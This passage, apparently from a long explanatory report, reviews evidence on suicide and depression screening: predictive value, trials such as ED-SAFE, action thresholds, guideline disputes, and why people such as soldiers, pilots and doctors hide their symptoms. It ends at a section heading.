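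The model was less useful in departments where nurses already screened every patient. In departments without universal screening, the tenth of visits with the highest scores included 29 of the 58 that preceded a suicide attempt. In departments with it, the top tenth included only 7 of 45. The numbers are small, and the two sets of departments treated different patients. Staff may also have prevented some attempts by acting on positive screens. Still, the hospital could not assume that a model that worked well in one department would work well in another.

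Questionnaires and records also differ in how well they predict suicide attempts over longer periods. Wilimitis and colleagues measured how well each method ranks visits by risk. The score for the C-SSRS answers fell from 84% for attempts within a week to 77% for attempts within six months, while the score for the records model, which draws on years of data, rose slightly from 73% to 76%.

One combined approach used the C-SSRS answers for anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the records model for everyone else. This produced some of the best rankings in the study. It also prevents a reassuring medical history from outweighing a patient's statement that they are suicidal.

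A simpler way for a hospital to flag fewer people is to act only on the most serious answers. At Vanderbilt, counting only the red tier as positive would have cut the share of visits flagged from about 4.5% to 2.4% and raised the PPV for an attempt within 30 days from 2.6% to 3.8%. This would have roughly halved the work, but missed another 32 of the 205 visits that preceded an attempt.

### Does finding more people prevent attempts?

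A screening programme can find many more people at risk without making them safer. The Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation (ED-SAFE), led by Edwin Boudreaux and Ivan Miller, compared usual care, universal screening alone, and universal screening plus an intervention for patients at risk. Eight American emergency departments went through these three phases in order between 2010 and 2013.

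Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, followed 1,376 of these patients for a year through phone interviews and medical records. The intervention consisted of a second assessment by the emergency doctor, a written safety plan, and up to seven phone calls over the following year. The callers, most of them psychologists, talked about risks, goals and treatment, and could also call a relative or friend the patient had chosen.

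| Phase | Patients followed | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening and intervention | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made no clear difference to suicide attempts, although it helped staff identify more people at risk. Adding the intervention reduced the share of patients who attempted suicide by almost 5 percentage points compared with usual care, or one fewer person making an attempt for every 22 patients treated. The number of attempts per patient fell by 30%.

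These results don't prove that screening alone is useless, because they are compatible with effects ranging from a 29% reduction in the number of suicide attempts to a 41% increase. More importantly, the researchers followed only patients who confirmed that they had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the past week, fewer than 1% of the 237,409 they assessed for the study. About 72% of those enrolled had attempted suicide at some point in their lives. Hospitals would have recognised many of these patients without universal screening, so the study could not show how much screening helps the people usual care misses.

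The evidence for the intervention is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers did not assign patients to phases at random, so other changes over time may have affected the results. The reduction in the share of patients who attempted suicide was not statistically significant in the simplest analysis, but it was after adjusting for differences between patients. Five patients died by suicide, two during usual care and three in the intervention phase, far too few to show any effect on deaths.

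Research staff also phoned patients in every phase to ask about suicidal thoughts and connected those at risk to a crisis line. This may have prevented some attempts in the usual-care group and made the intervention look less effective than it was.

Many patients received only part of the intervention. About 61% completed at least one call, and of those, only 37% said they had received a written safety plan. Doctors did some kind of risk assessment for almost 90% of patients, but the standard one was recorded for only 17 patients. The calls therefore seem the most likely source of any benefit, although Miller and colleagues point out that the voicemails and letters might also have helped.

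The intervention would probably help a smaller share of the people found only through universal screening, because fewer of them would attempt suicide without it. If 5% would do so within a year, and the intervention prevented one in five of those attempts, as it did in ED-SAFE, a hospital would have to treat 100 people to prevent one from making an attempt, compared with 22 in that trial.

A second trial, ED-SAFE 2, tested whether regular hospital staff could provide this kind of care. Eight emergency departments tried to screen more patients and to write safety plans with those going home. The share of patients who died by suicide or needed urgent care for suicidal thoughts or behaviour within six months was 21% before the changes, 22% while hospitals were making them, and 15.3% in the following year, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality. NIMH's *Emergency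 Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk* concludes that ordinary clinical staff could provide the care consistently.

The trial followed only patients who had screened positive, so it tested what hospitals did after a positive result. Nearly all the outcomes were hospital visits, and a patient who uses a safety plan to get through a crisis at home will have fewer visits without necessarily making fewer suicide attempts. Part of the fall could also come from screening more people, because this finds more patients at lower risk and so reduces the average risk among those who screen positive, even if nobody benefits.

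### Staff time and psychiatric beds

If screening takes one minute per patient, as Vanderbilt's researchers assumed, Parkland's staff would spend at least 300 hours a month screening patients in the emergency department, urgent care and inpatient units. The Vanderbilt researchers estimated that their hospital could save 50 hours a month by not questioning patients with the lowest risk scores. Of about 30,400 visits in that group, four preceded a suicide attempt.

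Assessing patients who screen positive takes much longer than screening and needs more specialised staff. Roaten and colleagues say the burden at Parkland was "not overwhelming", but Parkland had planned its clinical resources around the programme. Smith argues that the extra assessments strain psychiatric services that are already severely overstretched. Follow-up is even harder to fund. According to *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*, the original ED-SAFE intervention was cost-effective, but hospitals struggled to sustain it without research support. Screening is the easiest part of the programme to maintain, but there is no good evidence that screening alone prevents suicide attempts.

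Some patients who need a psychiatric bed have to wait for one in the emergency department, which hospitals call boarding. *Emergency Department Boarding for Psychiatric Hospitalization in Older Adults* (Schulte, Guasch and colleagues, 2026) attributes long waits to a shortage of inpatient places. It is unclear how much universal screening adds to boarding. At the southeastern medical centre, fewer than 1% of all screenings ended with the patient going to a psychiatric facility, and some of those patients had probably come for psychiatric care. But a few extra patients can fill a small department if each waits for days.

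Faster access to a psychiatrist might help. *Building and Sustaining a Statewide Telepsychiatry Network* describes a North Carolina programme in which psychiatrists assess emergency patients by video. Among patients who stayed more than two days, 62% went home when the service was running, compared with 43% when it was not. The share transferred to psychiatric hospitals fell from 46% to 29%. These were psychiatric patients in general, not people flagged by a screener, and other things may have differed between the two periods. Still, the results suggest that some patients wait for a bed they don't need because nobody qualified is available to discharge them.

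### The patients nobody asks

No programme reaches everyone. The non-profit health system recorded a screening at 95% of visits, and the Connecticut children's hospital completed the process at 85%. Nurses there completed fewer screenings in busy months and were more likely to miss boys and younger children. Betz, Arias and colleagues found that staff in the ED-SAFE hospitals recorded fewer screenings for older patients (*Screening for suicidal thoughts and behaviors in older adults*). *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* cites a 2025 study in which about a fifth of 284 hospitals had not introduced universal screening.

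Completion rates from hospital records don't show whether anyone asked the screening questions, because a nurse in a hurry can tick "no" without asking a patient who came in with a broken wrist. In *Clinician fidelity to suicide screening in the emergency department*, Boudreaux, Larkin and colleagues therefore counted an ED-SAFE screening as genuine only if the patient confirmed that someone had asked.

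Simpson and colleagues say that, in their experience, patients with no screening result are at higher risk of suicide than those who screen negative. If a hospital does not screen 10% of its patients, and their risk of attempting suicide is twice that of the rest, they would make up 18% of the patients who go on to attempt suicide. Even a perfect questionnaire could not identify them, because they never completed it.

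## When acting on a positive result does more good than harm

Whether a PPV is too low depends on what action follows a positive result. In the Denver study, 196 emergency patients screened positive for each one who then died by suicide. Few people would object if a nurse gave all 196 a helpline number, but almost everyone would object if the hospital locked them in a ward.

### The action threshold

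Suppose an organisation takes the same action for everyone it flags. Call the average benefit to a true positive B and the average harm to a false positive H, both compared with doing nothing. The action does more good than harm when

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × H

which is the same as

PPV > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so any unit works as long as both are measured in it.

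| Benefit to a true positive, compared with harm to a false positive | PPV needed |
|---|---|
| 500 times as large | 0.2% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| A quarter as large | 80% |

B depends on both the value of a life saved and how often the action makes a difference, so it is easy to overestimate B by counting only the first. A phone call that prevents one suicide attempt in ten has a tenth of the benefit of one that prevents them all.

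A helpline card is a cheap, safe action. In the earlier example of 100,000 adults, the scale flagged 10,300 people, of whom 360 (3.5%) would attempt suicide within a year. Suppose the card's average benefit to someone who would make an attempt is 500 times the slight annoyance it causes anyone else. The threshold for giving a card is then 0.2%, so everyone flagged should get one. But 240 of the 89,700 people the scale cleared (0.27%) would also attempt suicide. That is above the threshold too, so the organisation should skip the questionnaire and give everyone a card. A screen is only useful for deciding who gets help if the threshold lies between the risk among the people it clears and the risk among those it flags.

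Detention is very different because it is meant to prevent an attempt in the near future, and only 30 of the roughly 10,000 people flagged would attempt suicide within a month. If detention prevented half of those attempts, the organisation would detain about 670 people who were not going to make an attempt for each attempt it prevented. Hospitals avoid this by having a clinician assess people before deciding whether to detain them, and a score can be good enough to justify that assessment while being far too weak to justify detention.

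Taking away a service can harm true positives as well as false positives. If a support group excludes everyone with a high score, its suicidal members lose their support. Unless exclusion protects them from something worse, B is negative and no PPV is high enough to justify the policy. A more accurate questionnaire would still exclude the people who most need the group.

### When a PPV of 1% is enough

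Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate a prediction of suicide risk would have to be to justify offering help (*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*). They simulated American primary care practices that used a computer model to identify patients at high risk of suicide. Each flagged patient had an extra appointment costing $76, followed by one of two kinds of help.

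The cheaper option was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, at $96 per patient. The researchers assumed, based on earlier trials, that it reduced suicide attempts by 17%. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment, which cost $1,088 and was assumed to reduce attempts by 53%. They called a programme cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

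| | Phone follow-up | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| PPV needed for a suicide attempt within a year | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide within a year | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Sensitivity needed if specificity is 95% | 17% | 36% |

With a PPV of 0.8%, about 8 of every 1,000 people flagged would attempt suicide within a year, and the phone calls would prevent one or two of those attempts. They would prevent about one death for every 8,500 people flagged. This can still be worth the money because the calls are cheap and a suicide usually takes away many years of life. The scale in the example of 100,000 adults had a PPV of 0.08% for suicide within a year, which is barely high enough to justify phone calls and too low to justify CBT.

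Halving or doubling the population's suicide risk barely changed the PPV needed, but halving the effectiveness of each intervention would roughly double the PPV needed for attempts, to 1.6% for phone calls and 3.4% for CBT.

Ross and colleagues counted only money and time as harms to people with false positive results. They had no data from primary care on whether the help might increase stigma, so they left it out, along with the cost of training staff and setting up the system. Including these would raise the thresholds.

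### The dispute over prediction models

Critics of suicide prediction models usually focus on their low PPV. *Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths* reviewed 64 models from 17 studies and found that most had good overall accuracy but a PPV of 1% or less for death by suicide. *Suicide prediction models*, a critical review, concludes that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good, but that it is too early to judge what better ones could achieve.

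Simon, Shortreed and Coley defended suicide prediction models in *Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models* (2019). Simon had led the development of one that identified 48% of cases at a specificity of 95%, according to Ross and colleagues. At specificities above 99%, its PPV for suicide attempts could exceed 10%, but it missed more cases.

Ross and colleagues also point out that doctors routinely act on small risks. American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk exceeds 0.6% to 2%. Ross and colleagues compare three existing suicide prediction models with these thresholds. PPVs for suicide attempts were 2% to 6% in the two models that had figures for attempts, and PPVs for suicide deaths were 0.1% to 0.3% in the two that had figures for deaths.

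A model with a PPV of 1% can still be useful, as its defenders say, but it can't justify any action that would seriously harm the other 99% of the people it flags. The comparison with anticoagulants also assumes that the treatment works for the people the model flags. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence on effectiveness came from people who sought help at emergency departments, often after a suicide attempt. They recommend pilot studies and say that large-scale use would be premature.

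### A trial in which the help did not work

Less than a year later, a trial led by Simon tested two kinds of help for outpatients whom clinics had identified through routine depression questionnaires. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) randomised 18,882 people with frequent suicidal thoughts to three groups. One was offered care management with regular outreach, another was offered online training in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, and the third had only usual care. Staff provided both kinds of help mainly through online messages.

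Over 18 months, 172 people in the care management group harmed themselves, compared with 206 in the skills training group and 162 in usual care, out of about 6,200 in each group. Care management made no clear difference. Its 97.5% confidence interval ran from a 16% reduction in risk to a 37% increase, which just excludes the 17% reduction that Ross and colleagues assumed for phone follow-up. Skills training increased the risk by 29%, with an interval from 2% to 64%.

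The questionnaire was probably accurate enough. About 3% of the usual-care group harmed themselves within 18 months, well above the 0.8% a year needed to justify phone follow-up, although self-harm is a broader outcome than attempted suicide. The programme failed because the help did not work. When help has no benefit (B = 0), the action threshold is 100%, and for skills training B seems to have been negative.

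Other kinds of help may work better. Only 31% of people offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training took an active part, and about half of all participants were already patients at mental health clinics. In Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Simon and colleagues say their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk".

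The wider evidence is also discouraging, though less clear. In *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that advises on preventive care, pooled 12 trials of psychological interventions to prevent suicide, with 14,573 participants. The odds of a suicide attempt were 6% lower with the intervention, but the true effect could be anything from a 27% reduction to a 22% increase.

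### Does depression screening improve health?

The evidence for depression screening looks better, though it has limits. The USPSTF found 17 trials with 18,437 participants. In a pooled analysis of eight of them, screening programmes reduced the odds of being depressed about six months later by 40%. If 20% of the comparison group were depressed, about 13% of the screened group would be. But average symptom scores did not clearly improve, and 93% of participants across the trials were women, many of them pregnant or new mothers.

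Most of these programmes combined screening with extra support, such as a care manager who followed up with patients. If only the screened group gets a care manager, the trial can't show whether patients improved because of the questionnaire or the care manager. Only 4 of the 17 trials had a comparison group that was not screened. In the other 13, everyone completed the questionnaire, but only the intervention group's clinicians saw the results.

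Brett Thombs, who helped lead the pooled analysis of the PHQ-9 studies, has long argued that such trials do not test screening. Since screening is meant to find unrecognised depression, he thinks a trial should exclude patients already diagnosed or in treatment, randomise the rest before anyone is screened, and offer the same care to anyone in either group who is found to be depressed. Any difference in health between the groups would then come from the screening.

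That difference may be very small even if treatment works well. Suppose 500 of 10,000 adults have major depression. The USPSTF cites an estimate that about half of patients with depression are already identified, which leaves 250 unidentified. A questionnaire with 85% sensitivity would find about 210 of them. If half of those started treatment, and one in five recovered because of it, screening would lead to about 20 extra recoveries. The share of people with depression would fall from 5% to 4.8%, a change that most trials would be too small to detect.

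The clinic would also have to assess roughly 700 to 1,400 people with false positives. The assessment may do them little harm or even help, but treating them for depression they don't have could do real harm. In trials of newer antidepressants, 0.7% of adults taking the drug attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those taking a placebo. Someone with major depression may benefit enough to justify this risk, but someone without major depression takes the same risk for less benefit or none.

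### Suicide care in primary care

The most encouraging result on suicide prevention comes from 19 Kaiser Permanente primary care sites in Washington State, which saw 333,593 patients between 2015 and 2018. In *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care*, Richards, Cruz and colleagues compared outcomes before and after each site introduced a new suicide care programme. They chose the start dates at random, so they could separate the programme's effect from changes over time better than a simple before-and-after study could.

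Once a year, patients answered two questions about depression. Those who screened positive completed the rest of the PHQ-9, and anyone who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days then answered the C-SSRS. Staff were supposed to write a safety plan the same day with patients whose C-SSRS answers showed some planning or intent.

| Per 10,000 patients seen | Usual care | New programme |
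|---|---|---|
| Answered the two depression questions | 2,924 | 8,279 |
| Reported frequent suicidal thoughts | 200 | 225 |
| Reported recent planning or intent | 60 | 71 |
| Had a safety plan on record within 14 days | 33 | 38 |
| Attempted or died by suicide within 90 days | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The last row shows a 25% reduction in suicide attempts, or 1.5 fewer per 10,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.6. The count includes deaths, which were too few to analyse separately.

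The extra safety plans probably can't explain a reduction of this size. There were only 5.5 extra plans per 10,000 patients, so more than one in four of them would have had to prevent an attempt within 90 days. Very few screens identify a group in which even one person in ten would attempt suicide that soon. Better safety plans and short-term counselling from the sites' social workers may have helped too, and some of the reduction may be due to chance.

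Treatment for alcohol and drug problems may also have contributed. The sites introduced screening and care for these problems at the same time, and the share of patients screened for alcohol misuse rose from 20% to 85%. Richards and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the two programmes. Their results support offering the whole package but do not show that a suicide questionnaire alone would prevent attempts. The ED-SAFE trial tested screening alone in emergency departments and found no clear effect.

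### Can asking about suicide cause harm?

If asking about suicide gave people suicidal thoughts, screening would do harm before anyone acted on the result. The USPSTF found only one randomised trial of suicide risk screening in primary care. It tested for this effect over two weeks in 443 patients who had already screened positive for depression, comparing those who were screened for suicide risk with those who were not.

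Suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly between the groups. Screened patients scored somewhat higher on two of the three measures, but this could easily be chance. One participant attempted suicide. The trial is mildly reassuring, but it was too small and short to rule out a modest effect, and it included only people who were depressed.

The depression screening trials provide some indirect evidence. Across them, the USPSTF found no pattern of screening worsening any measured outcome. Only one trial, of 462 new mothers, specifically assessed harms, and it reported none. So there is little evidence that screening is harmful in a clinic, where someone can respond to the answers. These trials did not test what happens when a person reports suicidal thoughts and gets no reply, or loses access to something for reporting them.

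### What official bodies recommend

The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, including those who are pregnant or have recently given birth. It grades this recommendation B, meaning it is moderately certain that the overall benefit is moderate. The recommendation applies to people without a diagnosed mental disorder or recognised symptoms, and clinics need enough staff to diagnose and treat those who screen positive.

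The USPSTF found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening adults for suicide risk against the harms. It reached the same conclusion for young people in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*. This is not advice against screening, and clinicians can use their own judgment. Simon said the adult finding "will likely meet objections", according to Patient Care Online's *USPSTF*. The US Department of Veterans Affairs recommends suicide screening for all veterans.

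Canada's advice on depression screening is the opposite of the current American position. In 2005, its task force recommended screening adults in clinics that had dedicated staff to help manage treatment, much as the United States does now. It withdrew that advice in 2013 because it found no high-quality evidence of benefit, according to Medical Xpress' *Routine screening for depression not recommended for adults with no apparent symptoms* (2013). *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool* (Lang, Gray and LeBlanc, 2025) updated the guideline in October 2025.

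The new version still recommends against giving every adult a questionnaire, including those at higher risk because of childhood trauma or family history. The reason given in the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Screening for depression in adults* (2025) is that doing so "has little or no effect on health". The task force also advises against routine questionnaires during pregnancy and the year after birth, though it calls the evidence very uncertain in its *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*.

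The US and Canadian task forces seem to disagree mainly about what a screening trial should test. The USPSTF counts trials in which screened patients also got extra care, and it includes that care in its recommendation. The Canadian task force asks whether a questionnaire adds anything to good usual care, in which doctors already ask about mood when they have a reason to. A screening programme with a care manager could improve health even if the questionnaire alone does not.

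Both panels have since gone through political upheaval unrelated to depression. Canada's government suspended its task force in March 2025 after a dispute about breast cancer screening and launched a replacement committee in June 2026, according to Ritchie (2026), in *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force*. The depression update came out during the suspension.

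HHS named eight new members of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) in September 2026 (*Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). The panel met in November to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) lists a draft on perinatal depression among the topics, but not general screening of adults for depression or suicide risk, so the 2023 advice on those appears to stand.

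Britain's NICE advises clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, it also advises them not to use the scales to decide who should be offered treatment or who should be discharged.

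## Stigma, concealment and avoidance

Every calculation so far depends on people coming to be screened and answering truthfully. Some won't if they think an honest answer could lead to them losing their job or privacy, or being kept in hospital against their will.

Stigma from others is disapproval or unfair treatment because of a mental illness, such as an employer passing someone over for promotion after learning that they have depression. In self-stigma, people apply the same attitudes to themselves, so they can feel weak or ashamed even if nobody else knows. Concealment means answering falsely, such as choosing "not at all" for item 9 of the PHQ-9 despite having thoughts of suicide. Avoidance means staying away from a service that screens its users, or going to one that doesn't.

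Stigma, concealment and avoidance can each occur without the others. A pilot who sees depression as an ordinary illness may still hide it, because a diagnosis could ground them. Someone else may be deeply ashamed of their depression and still answer a doctor's questions honestly. An organisation that wants honest answers needs to know why people hide their symptoms, because a campaign against stigma would do little for a pilot who is afraid of being grounded.

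They often occur together. The review *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* describes pilots who see psychological difficulties as a sign of personal inadequacy, colleagues who may encourage each other to keep quiet, and employers whose policies may treat disclosure as a liability.

### What a positive result does to the person

Someone who is told they "screened positive for depression" has a label before any clinician has diagnosed them. In the general population, that label may well be wrong more often than right. It could still help if it leads them to talk to a doctor about something that has troubled them for months, but it could also lead them to see ordinary unhappiness as an illness.

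The psychologist Lucy Foulkes and her colleague Jack Andrews have suggested that this happens on a large scale. Their "prevalence inflation hypothesis" is that efforts to raise awareness of mental illness have partly caused the rise in reported cases. As The Conversation's *Do you have a mental illness?* explains it, some people with fairly mild or passing problems may wrongly diagnose themselves. The label may then change how they behave. Someone who mistakes ordinary nerves for an anxiety disorder might start turning down invitations, and avoiding frightening situations tends to make anxiety worse.

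The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. According to The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness*, about one in five children and young people in the UK now has a probable mental disorder, up from roughly one in ten in the 2000s and early 2010s, even though awareness has grown greatly. This increase fits the hypothesis, but it could also reflect a real increase in illness or a greater willingness to admit to symptoms. The same is true of the rise in the share of Americans scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

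The hypothesis is also about awareness campaigns, not screening results. A screening result is more personal than a poster, so it might have a stronger effect, but a clinician may be there to explain it. There is little direct evidence, because trials of depression screening have rarely looked for harms of any kind. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to randomise people who screen positive to hear their result or not, then separately analyse those who turn out not to be depressed.

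An organisation can at least avoid presenting a screening result as a diagnosis. It could tell people that their answers resemble those of people with depression, but that many people with the same result do not have depression.

### What happens to the answers

A questionnaire leaves a record of everyone who completes it, including people who screen negative. If the record includes their individual answers, it may show that a named person has thought about suicide.

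BetterHelp, an American online counselling service, had new customers complete a questionnaire before it matched them with a counsellor. Fortune (2023) reports that the questions covered suicidal thoughts and medication, and that BetterHelp promised during sign-up to use personal health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. The US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The commission also accused BetterHelp of falsely denying news reports in 2020 that it had revealed customers' data.

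BetterHelp settled the charges in 2023 for $7.8 million, and the final order banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The FTC said this was its first action to return money to consumers whose health data was compromised.

Users have a sensible reason to be careful about what they tell an online service, though we can't tell from one case how common such sharing is. Even an email address can be sensitive if it comes from a counselling service's sign-up form, because it suggests that the owner was looking for help. In *Increasing Access to Mental Health Services*, a study of what video game players want from such services, many participants asked for anonymity, and one wanted a "clear outline" of what was confidential.

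### Soldiers with and without their names

Some of the best evidence on concealment comes from the armed forces. American soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan had to complete a mental health questionnaire with their names on it. In 2008, researchers invited 2,500 soldiers from one infantry brigade to complete an anonymous survey at the same time, and 1,712 did. Both forms screened for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression, and both included item 9 of the PHQ-9.

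Depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and interest in receiving care were two to four times as common on the anonymous survey as on the named screening form, so the named form also missed many soldiers who wanted help. If the anonymous answers were honest, the routine screening found a quarter to a half of the soldiers who would have screened positive anonymously.

Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine form. That is too few to explain the whole gap. Other soldiers may have left out symptoms for practical reasons, such as not wanting appointments to delay their return home. Soldiers with symptoms may also have been keener than others to complete the anonymous survey, which could explain some of the gap.

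*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar test with British personnel in Iraq. The researchers alternated two versions of a questionnaire, only one of which asked for the person's name, service number and address. Everyone was free to refuse, but 611 of the 612 people approached took part.

| | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
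| Probable PTSD | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| "I would be seen as weak" | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| "It would be too embarrassing" | 41.6% | 32.5% |
| "It would affect my career" | 41.8% | 41.1% |

The PTSD result comes from only 15 people in the anonymous group and 5 in the named group, so the true difference could be very small or much larger. The difference for common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, could easily be due to chance. Fear and colleagues found that result puzzling and suggested that personnel might see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness.

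The British researchers promised all participants that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for care. People who gave their names still reported less PTSD than those who answered anonymously. They were also less willing to say that seeking help would embarrass them or make them seem weak, but equally willing to say that it would affect their career. This looks more like stigma than fear of official consequences. The American soldiers' answers could lead to a referral, which may be one reason why the gap between named and anonymous answers was wider in that study, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

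### Pilots and doctors

Pilots have to pass regular medical examinations to keep flying, and they can lose their medical certificate because of a mental health problem. In a survey of more than 3,600 American pilots, 56% said they had avoided health care for fear of losing their certificate (Hoffman, 2023, *Aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance due to fear for aeromedical certificate loss*). Among active-duty military pilots, the figure was 72%. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from the pilots' union ALPA, adds that about 27% had misrepresented or withheld information when they did seek care. These figures cover all kinds of health care, and not all the participants were airline pilots.

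Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, asked specifically about psychological symptoms in an anonymous questionnaire sent to members of the main French pilots' union. They analysed 1,220 responses. Of these pilots, 28% (36% of those who answered the question) had not wanted to tell their medical examiner about symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 54% (78% of those who answered) would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. About a fifth of the pilots skipped the first question, and nearly a third skipped the second.

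The pilots with the most symptoms were the most likely to hide them. Percheron and colleagues' figures imply that 27% of pilots with normal anxiety scores had hidden symptoms from the examiner, compared with 50% of those with borderline scores and 68% of those with the highest. An examiner who relies on what pilots report is therefore most likely to miss symptoms in the pilots who most need attention.

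In the previous year, 114 of the pilots had seen a psychiatrist or psychologist and 71 had seen a general practitioner for psychological reasons, but only 21 had gone to an occupational doctor or medical examiner. Avoiding the examiner may not have harmed the health of those who found good care elsewhere, but it left the people responsible for flight safety uninformed.

Blood and tissue tests can reveal drug use that pilots don't admit. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* (Pasha and Stokes, 2018) describes research on American pilots who died in accidents between 1990 and 2001. Toxicologists found a common type of antidepressant in 61 of them, which US rules did not allow pilots to take at the time. Medical records were available for 59 of the 61, and 56 of those pilots had never reported using an antidepressant. Some may have taken the drug for something other than depression.

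Pasha and Stokes also report that depression affected 1.9% of pilots in a New Zealand survey that was not anonymous, and 12.6% in an anonymous international one by Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*. Concealment may explain some of this gap, but the two surveys also covered different pilots and measured depression differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to anonymity. Wu and colleagues counted anyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which exaggerates the prevalence of depression, while the New Zealand pilots completed a medical questionnaire when renewing their certificates.

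American lawmakers have begun to treat concealment as a safety problem. In September 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill intended to reduce barriers to mental health treatment for pilots and air traffic controllers and speed up medical approvals (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). The bill aims to encourage early disclosure and treatment, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026).

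Doctors face a similar problem when they apply for a licence. *Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health* (2017) compared the wording of American licence applications with a survey of 5,829 physicians. Nearly 40% of the physicians said they would be reluctant to seek treatment for a mental health condition because of concerns about their licence. Only a third of states either asked nothing about mental health or asked only about conditions that currently impaired a doctor's work.

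Doctors in states with broader questions on both initial and renewal applications had 21% higher odds of being reluctant. This is a modest difference. If 37% of doctors were reluctant in the states with the narrowest questions, about 42% would be reluctant in the states with the broadest. Most of the reluctance must therefore have other causes, such as doctors not knowing what their state asks or not trusting the licensing board to ignore past treatment.

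By September 2025, 40 state medical boards had removed intrusive questions from their forms, according to the AMA's *Advocacy Update spotlight on removal of stigmatizing questions on applications* (2025). In January 2026, the District of Columbia's board recommended asking only about a condition that currently impairs judgement or the ability to practise, as MSDC's *DC Board of Medicine recommends best practice license language* (2026) reports. But doctors may remain afraid even after the forms change. In *Stigma and barriers to seeking mental health care among emergency department providers*, more than half of the trainee doctors surveyed still named licensing as a barrier to care. One interviewee said that medical students also worried about harming their applications for training posts.

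### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

Answering honestly can also have consequences that patients want to avoid. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 psychotherapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent gave practical consequences outside therapy as a reason, mainly forced hospitalization, which some expected if they mentioned even mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

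Everyone in that study had concealed suicidal thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is among therapy clients. But it suggests that some clients hide these thoughts because they overestimate how strongly a therapist would respond. A therapist could correct this by explaining in advance what would and would not lead to hospitalization.

A small study at Kaiser Permanente Washington (2019) looked at patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm at a visit in 2016 or 2017 and then attempted suicide within 60 days. In interviews, 26 of them said either that they had not been having suicidal thoughts at the time of the visit, or that they had not reported them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy. Greater honesty would have helped to identify only some of these patients, because the others had answered truthfully at the time.

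Estimates of how many people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves vary widely. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues) combined 94 studies with more than a million participants. Fewer than half had told anyone about their suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and only 38% had disclosed thoughts from the past month, according to a summary by one of the researchers in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*. But *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 76% of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told somebody. People have had longer to tell someone about thoughts from years ago, which may explain part of the difference.

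None of these figures measures concealment on a questionnaire. A person who has never raised the subject with friends or family may still say yes when a nurse asks. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that people who had told nobody tended to have few social contacts, so some of them may have had nobody to tell. They also had suicidal thoughts less often and were less likely to be severely distressed, the opposite of the pattern among the French pilots. The pilots risked their careers by disclosing, so the risk was greatest for those with the worst symptoms.

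### How concealment affects accuracy

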